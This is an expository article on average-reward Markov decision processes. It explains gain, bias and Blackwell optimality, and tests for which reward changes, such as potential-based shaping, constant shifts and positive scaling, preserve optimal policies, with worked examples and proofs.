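# Reward changes that preserve optimal policies under average-reward criteria

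## Average reward, bias and the ordering of optimality criteria

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward. Designers often change this reward by adding a bonus to speed up learning, dropping an awkward penalty, or rescaling one term against another. They usually hope that the best behaviour under the new reward is also the best under the old one, but whether it is depends on what "best" means. In a task that ends, total reward is the obvious measure. In a task that goes on for ever, such as restocking a warehouse or admitting jobs to a queue, total reward is usually infinite. One way round this is to discount future reward, so that a unit of reward t steps ahead counts as γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. The other is to rank behaviours by their average reward per step.

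The average-reward criterion leaves many policies tied, and theorists have developed a series of stricter criteria to break these ties. A reward change can preserve the optimal policies under one criterion but change them under a stricter one. For example, undiscounted shaping adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is some function of the state. This never changes a policy's average reward, but it can change which of the tied policies is optimal under a stricter criterion.

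### The model

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions. In state s, action a earns an expected reward r(s,a) and moves the process to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state. Fixing a stationary policy gives a Markov chain with a reward vector r, which has one entry per state, and a transition matrix P, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of going from s to s′ in one step.

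*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) sets out the usual classification of states and models. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if the process keeps returning to it forever and transient if the visits eventually stop. Recurrent states form classes. Once the process enters a class, it never leaves, and every state in the class leads to every other. A model is unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states, and multichain if some stationary policy has two or more recurrent classes. A model is communicating if every state can reach every other under some policy.

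Unichain and communicating models overlap, but neither kind contains the other. A model with two rooms, where the agent can stay or cross to the other room, is communicating. The policy of always staying has two recurrent classes, one per room, so the model is not unichain. A model in which every policy ends in the same inescapable state is unichain but not communicating. The results below are for finite unichain models unless stated otherwise.

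### Gain

The average reward of a policy, its gain, goes back to Howard's work of 1960. In matrix form

g = P∗r, where P∗ = lim (1/T)(I + P + P² + … + Pᵀ⁻¹) as T grows.

Row s of P∗ gives the long-run fraction of time that the process spends in each state after starting from s. The powers of the transition matrix are averaged because they don't converge when the chain is periodic. In a two-state cycle, for example, the powers alternate forever, but their averages converge. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* that all rows of P∗ are the same in a unichain model, so the gain is the same from every starting state. Transient states have zero weight in the gain. A gain-optimal policy has the highest gain from every state.

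Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the average-reward criterion "underselective". A warehouse manager could follow any ordering rule for any finite time, then switch to a gain-optimal rule, and still achieve the best possible average cost. Their smallest example has a start state and an absorbing state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the start state, the agent chooses between action a, which gives a reward of 100, and action b, which gives a reward of 1. Both actions lead directly to the absorbing state. Every policy therefore has gain 1, even though choosing a earns 99 more in total than choosing b.

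The difference is plain there because the agent visits the start state only once. It can also arise between policies that return to the same choice forever. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example with three states, where the only choice is in state 1. Loop A goes from state 1 to state 0 for a reward of 2 and comes back for a reward of 0. Loop B goes from state 1 to state 2 for a reward of 0 and comes back for a reward of 2. Starting from state 1, loop A yields 2, 0, 2, 0, and loop B yields 0, 2, 0, 2. Each policy spends half its time in state 1 and half in the other state of its loop, so both have gain 1, but loop A receives each reward of 2 one step earlier.

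### Bias

Bias measures the effect of receiving reward earlier. The bias h(s) of a policy is the expected sum of reward minus gain over all future steps, starting from state s. In a periodic chain the running totals may not converge, so the definition uses their long-run average instead. For loop A, starting from state 1, reward minus gain alternates between +1 and −1, so the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, which average +0.5. For loop B the running totals are −1, 0, −1, 0, and so on, which average −0.5.

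Dewanto and colleagues give a helpful reading of the number. Plot the expected total reward against the number of steps τ, and it settles around the line gτ + h(s): the gain is the slope and the bias is the intercept. In closed form

h = (I − P + P∗)⁻¹(I − P∗)r.

Equivalently, h is the unique solution of g + h = r + Ph that satisfies P∗h = 0, as Sladký (1974) sets out in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*. The second condition fixes the level of the bias by requiring it to average zero over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The equations give these values for the two loops.

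| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias under loop A | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Bias under loop B | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The two rows differ by exactly 1 in every column, so the normalisation matters. Many learning algorithms work with relative values, meaning the bias minus its value at some reference state. Dewanto and colleagues note that the literature often calls these "the bias" too. Relative to state 1, both loops have the values −1, 0 and +1, so relative values cannot distinguish them.

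A bias-optimal policy is a gain-optimal policy whose bias is the highest from every state. Loop A is bias-optimal and loop B is not.

### The average-reward optimality equation

To find good policies without trying each in turn, one solves the equation

g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + E h(s′)], for every state s,

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. A Bellman-optimal policy takes, in every state, an action that attains this maximum. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, use the term in this sense and note that Bellman optimality is stronger than gain optimality.

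One half of that claim has a short proof. Let g and h solve the equation, and consider any policy with transition matrix P′, reward vector r′ and gain g′. Since no action beats the maximum, r′ + P′h ≤ g + h in every state. Multiplying both sides by the policy's long-run matrix P′∗ cancels the terms in h, because P′∗P′ = P′∗, and leaves g′ ≤ g. Equality holds for a policy that attains the maximum in every state. So g is the optimal gain, and every Bellman-optimal policy is gain-optimal.

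The converse fails in Lewis and Puterman's example. With h set to zero in the absorbing state, the equation for the start state is 1 + h = max(100, 1), so h = 99 there. Action b falls short of the maximum by 99, but the policy that takes it is still gain-optimal because a one-time loss does not affect the average.

The equation determines g but does not fully determine h. Adding a constant c to h adds c to both sides, so h + c is a solution whenever h is. Dewanto and colleagues make the same point by counting one equation per state and one more unknown than equations. In a unichain model, any two solutions for h differ only by a constant. Suppose h and k are both solutions, and let d = k − h.

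- Take a policy that attains the maximum for h, with transition matrix P. It satisfies the equation for h exactly and the one for k with an inequality, which gives d ≥ Pd. Applying this repeatedly and averaging gives d ≥ P∗d, so d is constant on the policy's recurrent class and takes its lowest value there.
- Take a policy that attains the maximum for k. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that d takes its highest value throughout that policy's recurrent class.
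- If these two recurrent classes had no state in common, one could follow each policy on its own class and obtain a policy with two recurrent classes. A unichain model has no such policy. The classes therefore share a state, where d is at once lowest and highest, and d is constant.

In multichain models, even communicating ones, solutions h of the optimality equation can differ by more than an additive constant. Suppose there are two rooms, and staying in either gives reward 0 while crossing gives reward −1. The optimal gain is 0, and any h whose values in the two rooms differ by at most 1 solves the equation.

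In the two-loop example, with loop A's bias as h, the actions in state 1 give 2 + (−0.5) = 1.5 for loop A and 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 for loop B. Both values equal g + h(1) = 1 + 0.5, so both loops are Bellman-optimal, although only loop A is bias-optimal. Schneckenreither explains that once the agent has settled on loop A, a single trip round loop B collects the same amount of reward. The equation compares only one-step changes against a fixed h. Going round B forever is not bias-optimal, and discounting shows why.

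### Discounted value near γ = 1

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, studied the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one. Howard had already treated both, and Blackwell considered the limiting method simpler. It rests on an expansion of a policy's discounted value V_γ(s), the expected sum of γᵗ times the reward at step t:

V_γ(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + a term that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

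Blackwell proved this truncated form. Miller and Veinott later derived the full Laurent expansion, in which the vanishing term is a sum of further coefficients times increasing powers of (1−γ)/γ. Recent papers usually cite Puterman's 1994 textbook, *Markov Decision Processes*, for both results.

The two loops are simple enough to expand by hand. From state 1,

- loop A is worth 2 + 2γ² + 2γ⁴ + … = 2/(1−γ²) = 1/(1−γ) + 1/(1+γ);
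- loop B is worth 2γ + 2γ³ + … = 2γ/(1−γ²) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1+γ).

The shared term 1/(1−γ) is the gain, 1, divided by 1−γ. As γ approaches 1, the remainders tend to the two biases, +0.5 and −0.5. At γ = 0.99, the values are about 100.50 and 99.50.

Schneckenreither computes a discounted value of 100.482 at γ = 0.99 for an agent that goes round loop B once and loop A ever after, compared with 100.502 for always taking loop A. The single detour lowers the value by 2(1−γ), which tends to 0 as γ → 1, so the optimality equation has a tie. A policy that always takes B loses this amount every second step. The discounted sum of these losses is 2(1−γ)/(1−γ²) = 2/(1+γ), which tends to 1, the difference in bias.

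Veinott (1969) turned the expansion into a family of criteria. A policy π is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, if for every other policy and every start state

lim (1−γ)⁻ⁿ [V_γ of π − V_γ of the other policy] ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1.

At n = −1 the factor is (1−γ), which cancels the growth of the first term and leaves the difference in gain, so (−1)-discount optimality is gain optimality. At n = 0 there is no factor. A policy with lower gain loses by an amount that grows without bound, and between policies of equal gain the limit is the difference in bias, so 0-discount optimality is bias optimality. Larger values of n add later coefficients to the comparison. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) describe how to compute each coefficient as the bias the policy would have if its reward were minus the previous coefficient.

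Blackwell optimality is the strictest criterion in the family. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and Blackwell proved that a finite model always has one. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Veinott showed that the n-discount criteria eventually stop getting stricter as n increases, because n-discount optimality with n equal to the number of states is already Blackwell optimality.

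How close γ must be to 1 depends on the model, and the threshold is called the Blackwell discount factor. Loop A is optimal at every γ. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) reuses a two-state example of Puterman's in which all policies have gain −1 and discounting selects the best of them only when γ is above 10/11. A smaller γ can even lead to a policy with suboptimal gain. In Schneckenreither's example, a robot chooses between a printer round with gain 1 and a mail round with gain 2, and the discounted criterion favours the printer round when γ is below about 0.80.

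Older papers use different names for these criteria. Blackwell wrote "optimal" for what is now called Blackwell-optimal, and "nearly optimal" for a policy whose discounted value comes arbitrarily close to the best attainable as γ approaches 1. Sladký notes that near-optimality in this sense is 0-discount optimality, or bias optimality. Zurek and Chen (2026) still use this definition in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, where a policy is bias-optimal if its discounted shortfall tends to zero. Loop B is not bias-optimal, because its shortfall tends to 1.

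### How the criteria nest

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is bias-optimal, every bias-optimal policy is Bellman-optimal, and every Bellman-optimal policy is gain-optimal. The last implication follows from the earlier calculation with P′∗.

The expansion implies that a Blackwell-optimal policy is also bias-optimal. If a policy's discounted value is at least that of any rival for all γ near 1, multiplying the difference by (1−γ) and letting γ approach 1 shows that its gain is at least the rival's. If the gains are equal, the first terms cancel, and taking the limit of the remaining difference shows that its bias is at least the rival's too.

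*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) states that the optimal bias solves the Bellman optimality equation. In the unichain case, this has a short proof. Suppose a bias-optimal policy has gain g and bias h, and that in some state s another action a makes r(s,a) + E h(s′) exceed g + h(s) by some δ > 0. A new policy uses a in s and is otherwise unchanged. Multiplying by the new policy's long-run matrix shows that the gain rises by δ times the fraction of time spent in s. The old policy was gain-optimal, so this fraction must be zero, and s is transient under the new policy. The switch therefore leaves the recurrent class and its biases unchanged, while every visit to s adds δ. The bias at s rises by at least δ, which contradicts the old policy's bias optimality.

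None of the three implications holds in reverse. Two of the counterexamples have already been given, and the third separates bias optimality from Blackwell optimality. From a start state, the agent can receive either a reward of 1 now and 0 on the next step, or 0 now and 1 on the next step. It then enters an absorbing state with reward 0. Both policies have gain 0 and a bias of 1 at the start, so both are bias-optimal. Their discounted values are 1 and γ, so waiting is worse at every γ below 1 and is not Blackwell-optimal. It also fails the test at n = 1, where the limit is (γ − 1)/(1 − γ) = −1.

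| Policy | Gain-optimal | Bellman-optimal | Bias-optimal | Blackwell-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action b (1 instead of 100, once) | yes | no | no | no |
| Loop B (0, 2, 0, 2, …) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Waiting a step for the reward of 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Loop A (2, 0, 2, 0, …) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The criteria in the upper part of the hierarchy often coincide. If a model has only one Bellman-optimal policy, that policy is also the only bias-optimal and the only Blackwell-optimal one, a result Boone and Tuynman take from Puterman. The test for uniqueness uses the gaps g + h(s) − r(s,a) − E h(s′), which measure how far each action falls short of the maximum. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, defines them with the optimal bias as h and notes that they are never negative in communicating models. Boone and Tuynman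 show that, in such a model, a policy with a single recurrent class is the unique Bellman-optimal policy if every action it does not take has a strictly positive gap, computed with the policy's own gain and bias. This check takes little computation once the policy is known.

Uniqueness also determines what an agent can establish from data. Boone and Tuynman consider two policies with average rewards 2 and 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ = 0, the gains tie and bias breaks the tie, but no finite amount of noisy data can show that θ is exactly zero. They prove that in communicating models, a learning algorithm can stop with a guaranteed answer only when the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, whether the target is gain, bias or Blackwell optimality. The two-loop example fails this condition because the gap for loop B is zero. Raising either reward in loop B by 0.001 increases the loop's gain to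 1.0005, which makes loop A suboptimal under all three criteria.

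## Checking whether a reward change alters any policy's average reward

Suppose a designer replaces the reward r(s,a) with r(s,a) + d(s,a). If the change also depends on the next state, d(s,a) stands for its expected value over next states, given s and a.

Whether a reward change is acceptable depends on whether it must preserve every policy's gain up to a constant shared by all policies, only the ranking of policies by gain, or only the set of gain-optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) draws similar distinctions for discounted tasks, classifying reward changes by which quantities derived from the reward they preserve.

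These aims differ even in a model with one state and three actions, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 3 per step. Adding 5 to each reward raises every policy's gain by 5. Doubling the rewards changes the gains by different amounts but keeps their order. Raising the middle reward from 1 to 2 keeps the order of the three actions, so the third is still best, but it changes the order of randomised policies. A policy that chooses the actions with rewards 0 and 3 with equal probability has a gain of 1.5, which is higher than the middle action's gain before the change and lower than its gain afterwards.

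The models in which a bonus must be safe also depend on what the designer knows about the environment. If the bonus is for one simulator with known transition probabilities, it has to be safe only in that model, but a robot that will work in many buildings needs a bonus that is safe in many models. A single known model is easier to check because each policy's gain is then a linear function of the reward.

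### Gain as a weighted sum of rewards

Let x(s,a) be the long-run fraction of steps on which the process is in state s and the policy takes action a. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows Puterman's textbook in defining it as

x(s,a) = lim (1/T) × the sum over the first T steps of the probability of being in s and taking a,

and notes that in a unichain model it does not depend on the start state. The gain is then the sum of x(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs. This is the formula g = P∗r with each state's share of time split among its actions. Changing the reward by d therefore changes the gain by the sum of x(s,a) d(s,a), and what remains is to find out which frequencies x are possible.

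They cannot be negative, and they sum to 1. They also satisfy flow balance, which for every state s reads

sum over a of x(s,a) = sum over s′ and a′ of x(s′,a′) p(s|s′,a′).

The left side is the fraction of steps on which the process leaves s, and the right side is the fraction on which it arrives at s. A step that stays in s counts as both. In any run, the numbers of arrivals and departures differ by at most one, so the two long-run fractions are equal.

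Luo and Pappas (2026) prove in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that, for unichain models, these conditions describe the attainable frequencies exactly. If x satisfies them, a policy can attain it by taking action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. (In states where the sum is zero, any action will do.) The possible frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and its corners are the frequencies of deterministic policies. Every other x is a weighted average of corners, so a change that raises the gain of each deterministic policy by c raises every policy's gain by c. One could check the deterministic policies one by one, but with 20 states and three actions in each there are about 3.5 billion of them.

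In communicating models, stationary policies may not attain every point that satisfies flow balance. In the two-room model, staying half the time in each room and never crossing satisfies flow balance, but no stationary policy does this from a given start, since an agent that never crosses stays where it began. A stationary policy can come close by crossing very rarely. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that stationary policies attain every interior point and every corner of the polytope, so they can miss only other boundary points.

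### The changes that shift every gain equally

In a communicating model, a change d alters every policy's gain by the same amount c if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

d(s,a) = c + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for every state s and action a,

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. With c = 0 this is undiscounted shaping, and no gain changes at all.

The "if" half holds in any finite model. Over T steps, the shaping terms Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) telescope to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). This difference is bounded, so its contribution to the average reward goes to zero as T grows. *A Potential Reduction Algorithm for Two-person Zero-sum Mean Payoff Stochastic Games* (2015) gives this argument for games in which one player tries to raise the average payoff per step and the other tries to lower it, and credits the transformation to Tibor Gallai in 1958. According to *The GKK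 Algorithm is the Fastest over Simple Mean-Payoff Games* (2021), Gallai was working on network problems such as shortest paths, and researchers on mean-payoff games later rediscovered the idea many times. They use potentials to solve games. For example, in the games studied in *A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (2015), a suitable potential changes the payoffs so that the best immediate move is also the best in the long run.

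For the "only if" half, we treat d as a reward. By assumption every policy has gain c under d, so the optimal gain is also c, and some function h solves the optimality equation with d in place of r. The gaps c + h(s) − d(s,a) − E h(s′) are therefore never negative. We now choose a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, note that a model is communicating exactly when all such policies are recurrent, meaning here that they keep returning to every state. The frequency x(s,a) is therefore positive for every pair. When we average the gaps using these frequencies as weights, flow balance cancels the two terms in h, and the average of d is c, so the average gap is c − c = 0. Since the gaps are non-negative and the weights are positive, every gap must be zero. Hence d(s,a)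 = c + h(s) − E h(s′) for every pair, and Φ = −h is the required potential.

The potential Φ is therefore minus the bias of the reward change, up to an additive constant. Dewanto and colleagues mention that some authors already call bias values "potential values", by analogy with potential energy, where only differences matter. Only differences in Φ matter here too, so adding a constant to Φ changes nothing.

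The formula needs a separate c because a constant potential produces no shift without discounting. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, under discounting, the constant potential c/(γ − 1) already shifts the reward by c at every step.

A hand-made bonus will rarely have the required form by chance. Luo and Pappas show that flow balance and the sum-to-1 condition together contain one independent equation per state. The formula for d has the same number of free numbers, namely c and the values of Φ at all states but one, measured relative to that one. In a model with 10 states and four actions in each, d has 40 entries but only 10 free numbers, so an acceptable change has to meet 30 separate conditions.

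The reward change d can take any value in states that are transient under every policy, because state-action pairs there have frequency zero whatever the policy and so don't affect any gain. Zurek and Chen call a model weakly communicating if it consists of a closed communicating part and possibly some of these transient states, and Yu and colleagues note that every unichain model is weakly communicating. In Lewis and Puterman's example, cutting the one-time reward of 100 to 1 leaves both policies with gain 1, yet no potential fits the change. The absorbing state requires c = 0, and the start state would then need Φ(absorbing) − Φ(start) to equal both −99 and 0. The test therefore has to leave out pairs in states that are transient under every policy. These states can be found by drawing an arrow for every transition that some action makes possible. In a unichain model, exactly one group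 of mutually reachable states has no arrow leading out, and the states outside that group are the transient ones.

In other multichain models, the test applies separately to each communicating part where the agent can stay forever. Each part can have its own potential, but c must be the same in all of them.

### Solving for the potential

When the transition probabilities are known, the condition is a system of linear equations, one per state-action pair. The unknowns are c and the values of Φ, with Φ set to 0 in one reference state. If the system has a solution, the change shifts every policy's gain by c; otherwise, it shifts some policies' gains by more than others'.

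An example model has three states and four deterministic moves. The agent has a choice only in state 2, where it can return to state 1 or go on to state 3.

| Move | Change d | Φ(next) − Φ(current) | Altered change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 | +3 |
| 2 → 1 | −3 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |
| 2 → 3 | −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | −1 |
| 3 → 1 | −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

With Φ(1) = 0, the first two moves give c + Φ(2) = 3 and c − Φ(2) = −3, so c = 0 and Φ(2) = 3. The third move gives Φ(3) = 2. These values also satisfy the fourth move's equation, since 0 − 2 = −2, so the change doesn't alter any policy's gain.

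In the last column, the entry for the move from 3 to 1 is −1 instead. The first three equations still give Φ = (0, 3, 2), but the fourth becomes −2 = −1, so the test fails. The long loop 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 earns an extra 1 every three steps, or 1/3 per step, while the short loop 1 → 2 → 1 earns nothing extra.

In larger models, a least-squares solver can find the best fit to d. The residuals, the parts of d that the fit leaves unexplained, should be zero up to rounding error. If they aren't, they still limit the harm the change can do, because each policy's gain changes by the fitted c plus a weighted average of the residuals. For the altered change, the fit gives c = 2/9 and residuals of −1/9, −1/3, 2/9 and 2/9. Every gain therefore changes by between 2/9 − 1/3 = −1/9 and 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9. The true changes, 0 and 1/3, lie inside this range.

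A linear program gives the exact range. The largest change in any policy's gain is the smallest number t for which some potential satisfies

d(s,a) − E[Φ(s′)] + Φ(s) ≤ t for every pair.

Reversing the inequality and finding the largest t gives the smallest change. *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (2016) proves the corresponding statements for games with two players and random moves, but a designer testing a reward needs only the one-player case. In the example, the potential (0, 8/3, 4/3) makes the left side at most 1/3 on all four moves, so no policy gains more than 1/3 in average reward.

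### Adding up the change around cycles

If all transitions are deterministic, the check doesn't require the equations. *Tropical Bi-Objective Pseudolinear Optimization as Parametric Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) describes how, once both players in a deterministic mean-payoff game have fixed their strategies, each starting point leads into a single cycle, and the payoff is the average around that cycle. With one agent, each deterministic policy likewise ends up repeating a cycle, and any cycle that visits no state twice is repeated by some policy. All gains therefore shift by c exactly when d sums to c times the number of moves around every such cycle. In the example, the original change sums to 0 around both cycles, while the altered one sums to 0 around the short cycle and 1 around the long one.

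A large graph may have too many cycles to list. Drabik, Dürr and colleagues (2025) check whether a weighted graph has two cycles with different averages without listing the cycles. The same question arises for them in automata theory, in *Fine-Grained Complexity of Ambiguity Problems on Automata and Directed Graphs*.

- Find any cycle and compute its average, c. Subtract c from the value of every move.
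- Set Φ to 0 in some state and explore the graph from there. On reaching a new state v from a state u, set Φ(v) to Φ(u) plus the reduced value of the move.
- Check every move, including those that led to states already visited. If the reduced value always equals Φ(next) − Φ(current), all cycles have average c.

The method assumes that every state can reach every other state, which for deterministic transitions means that the model is communicating. Its running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of moves.

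Drabik and colleagues also explain why a single mismatch is enough to show that some cycle has a non-zero total. If the move from u to v doesn't match the potentials, there are two routes from the start to v with different totals. Completing both with the same route back to the start gives two closed walks with different totals, so at least one total is non-zero. That walk splits into cycles, at least one of which must also have a non-zero total.

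The mismatch does not show which entry is wrong. In the example it appears on the move from 3 to 1, but the change can be repaired by subtracting 1 from the entry for that move, subtracting 1 from the entry for the move from 2 to 3, or raising the entry for the move from 2 to 1 by 2/3, to −7/3. After the third repair both cycles average 1/3, so every gain rises by 1/3 and the ranking of policies does not change.

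A cycle with a total of zero can still contain large rewards. The agent gets +3 each time it moves from 1 to 2 and loses it later in the loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the claim, sometimes made about shaping in general, that a cycle generates no shaping reward, since single transitions in it can have positive rewards.

### Random transitions and uncertain models

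When transitions are random, a test that adds up d around cycles can reject a harmless change. Suppose that in state 1 an agent can wait, which keeps it there, or try a task. A try moves it to state 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in state 1. From state 2 it always returns to state 1. The designer adds 1 to the reward for every try, subtracts 2 from the reward for every return, and leaves the reward for waiting unchanged. With Φ(1) = 0, Φ(2) = 2 and c = 0, all three equations hold, because a try raises the expected potential by 1, so no policy's gain changes. Yet a failed try is a one-move cycle with total +1, and a successful try followed by a return is a cycle with total −1.

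This change is harmless only because the success rate is exactly 1/2. If a try succeeds with probability q, an agent that always tries spends 1/(1 + q) of its steps in state 1 and q/(1 + q) in state 2, so the change alters its gain by (1 − 2q)/(1 + q). At q = 0.4, the change raises that agent's gain by about 0.14 but doesn't affect the gain of an agent that always waits. A designer who estimates q from data therefore can't rely on the test.

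Making the change depend on the transition fixes this. Adding +2 for a successful try, 0 for a failed one and −2 for the return gives the same expected change when q = 1/2, but the change on each transition now equals Φ(next) − Φ(current). The changes therefore sum to zero around every cycle, and no policy's gain changes at any q.

If a designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, the only safe reward change is a difference in potential between successive states, plus an optional constant c per step. For any cycle, some choice of probabilities keeps the agent on it almost all the time. The change must therefore average c around every cycle to shift average reward by c under every choice. If every state can reach every other, any such change is a potential difference plus c.

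The same cycle condition appears in research on the variance of sums along Markov chains. Kropf (2015), in *Variance and Covariance of Several Simultaneous Outputs of a Markov Chain*, attaches a number to each transition and studies the running total along a random path. For an aperiodic chain with one recurrent class, the variance of this total grows in proportion to the number of steps unless the numbers on every cycle in that class sum to the same constant times the cycle's length. For given numbers, whether this condition holds depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. *The generalized Alice HH vs Bob HT problem* (2025) reaches a similar result for numbers attached to states, and shows that when the variance does not grow this way, the total always stays within a fixed distance of a constant times the number of steps.

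These results also show that the two versions of the bonus add different amounts of noise. When the agent always tries and q = 1/2, both add nothing on average. But the total from the fixed bonus of +1 per try drifts further and further from zero, and a learning algorithm has to average out this extra noise. The total from the bonus given on success can never exceed 2.

For discounted rewards, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that discounted shaping is the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies for all transition probabilities. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that this often remains true when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds two qualifications: the result also allows positive scaling of the reward, and it assumes nothing further about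 the transitions or the original reward.

### When only the ranking has to survive

Multiplying the reward by a positive number α multiplies every gain by α. So every reward of the form

α r(s,a) + c + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), with α > 0,

ranks the policies as r does. In unichain and communicating models no other reward does so for all stationary policies, including randomised ones. Two exceptions are easy to state. Pairs that are transient under every policy can again have any reward, and if all policies tie under r, they only have to tie under the new reward too.

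The proof in a unichain model compares each policy with a mixture of two others. Suppose r and r′ give the same ranking. Take a policy with the lowest gain under r and one with the highest, and let α be the gap between their gains under r′ divided by the gap under r. Because the ranking is the same, α is positive. For any third policy, mix the state-action frequencies of the first two until the mixture has the same gain under r as the third. Some stationary policy attains the mixture and ties with the third policy under r, so the two must also tie under r′. The third policy's gain therefore lies the same fraction of the way from lowest to highest under both rewards. So r′ − αr gives every policy the same gain, and by the earlier result it has the form c + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). In a communicating model, the mixture may be one of the missing boundary points. Moving the mixture and the third policy's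 frequencies slightly towards the same interior point avoids this problem.

One can test the ranking by solving the same linear system for r′, with α as an additional unknown, and checking that α is positive. Unlike the test for equal shifts, this test uses the original reward. In the three-state example, the altered change adds 1/3 to the gain of the long loop.

- If the original reward pays 1 for the move from 3 to 1 and nothing else, the short and long loops have gains 0 and 1/3. After the change they have 0 and 2/3. The ranking survives, with α = 2.
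- If it pays 1/2 for the move from 2 to 1 and nothing else, the gains are 1/4 and 0. After the change they are 1/4 and 1/3, so the order is reversed.

A change that preserves the gain-optimal policies for every original reward must shift all policies' gains equally. To see why, suppose a change d does not, and the original reward is −d/2. The new reward is then d/2, which reverses the ranking of policies and makes the worst ones the best. This restriction matters to a designer who does not know the original reward or who wants one bonus that works with many rewards. When the original reward is known, many more changes are safe. For example, lowering the reward of an action that no gain-optimal policy takes can lower the gains of other policies, but the gain-optimal policies stay the same.

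## Why temporary rewards do not affect gain optimality

Some reward changes do not change any policy's gain because they add only a bounded total reward. Suppose a change adds an expected amount D to a policy's total reward over the first T steps, and D stays between −M and M however large T is. The change then adds D/T to the average reward, which tends to zero as T grows because it lies between −M/T and M/T. The policy's gain therefore stays the same. If every policy has such a bound, even if M differs between policies, the gain-optimal policies stay the same.

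Undiscounted shaping in a finite model is one case, with M equal to the difference between the largest and smallest values of Φ, and a one-off reward is another. In Lewis and Puterman's example, a first reward of either 100 or 1 is followed by 1 per step. The totals after T steps are T + 99 and T, so the averages are 1 + 99/T and 1. The first average is 10.9 after 10 steps, about 1.1 after 1,000 steps and about 1.0001 after a million. The gain is 1 for any finite first reward, positive or negative.

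A bounded total is sufficient to leave the gain unchanged, but not necessary. A bonus of 1/√t at step t adds up to about 2√T over T steps, which grows without limit, but its average of about 2/√T still tends to zero.

The bound has to hold for every policy, including ones the designer didn't anticipate. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 10 for picking up a key. If it can never put the key down, the bonus is temporary and doesn't change any policy's gain. But if it can drop the key and pick it up again, a policy that alternates between the two earns an average bonus of 5 per step indefinitely.

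One-off rewards can still distort a simulation because it has to stop after finitely many steps. To detect a difference of δ between two gains when one-off rewards could differ by M, the run has to be much longer than M/δ steps. If M is 99 and δ is 0.01, that means much longer than 9,900 steps. Leaving out an initial warm-up period removes most of the distortion.

Lewis and Puterman's warehouse manager may follow any ordering rule for a finite time before switching to an optimal one, and need not fix the date of the switch in advance. Suppose the interim rule costs at most L per day more than the lowest achievable average cost. The expected excess on day t is then at most L times the probability that the manager has not yet switched. If the warehouse has limited capacity, any stock left over at the switch adds only a one-off cost. The long-run average excess is therefore at most L times the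 probability that the manager never switches.

### Rewards and choices in transient states

The delay does not reduce the manager's gain because later orders can correct any stock level. But some mistakes are permanent. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* gives the example of an agent that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back up. In multichain models, it is therefore important to distinguish the rewards in transient states from the choices the agent makes there.

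In a finite model, the rewards in a policy's transient states do not affect its gain. The policy spends a finite expected number of steps in those states, so their rewards change the expected total reward by at most that number times the largest absolute reward. The choices made in those states can still affect the gain a great deal. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, the right door leads to a room that gives 2 per step, and the agent can leave neither room. Subtracting a million from the reward for choosing the right door changes no policy's gain, and going right is still the only gain-optimal choice. But choosing the left door lowers the gain from 2 to 1, although the agent makes this choice only once.

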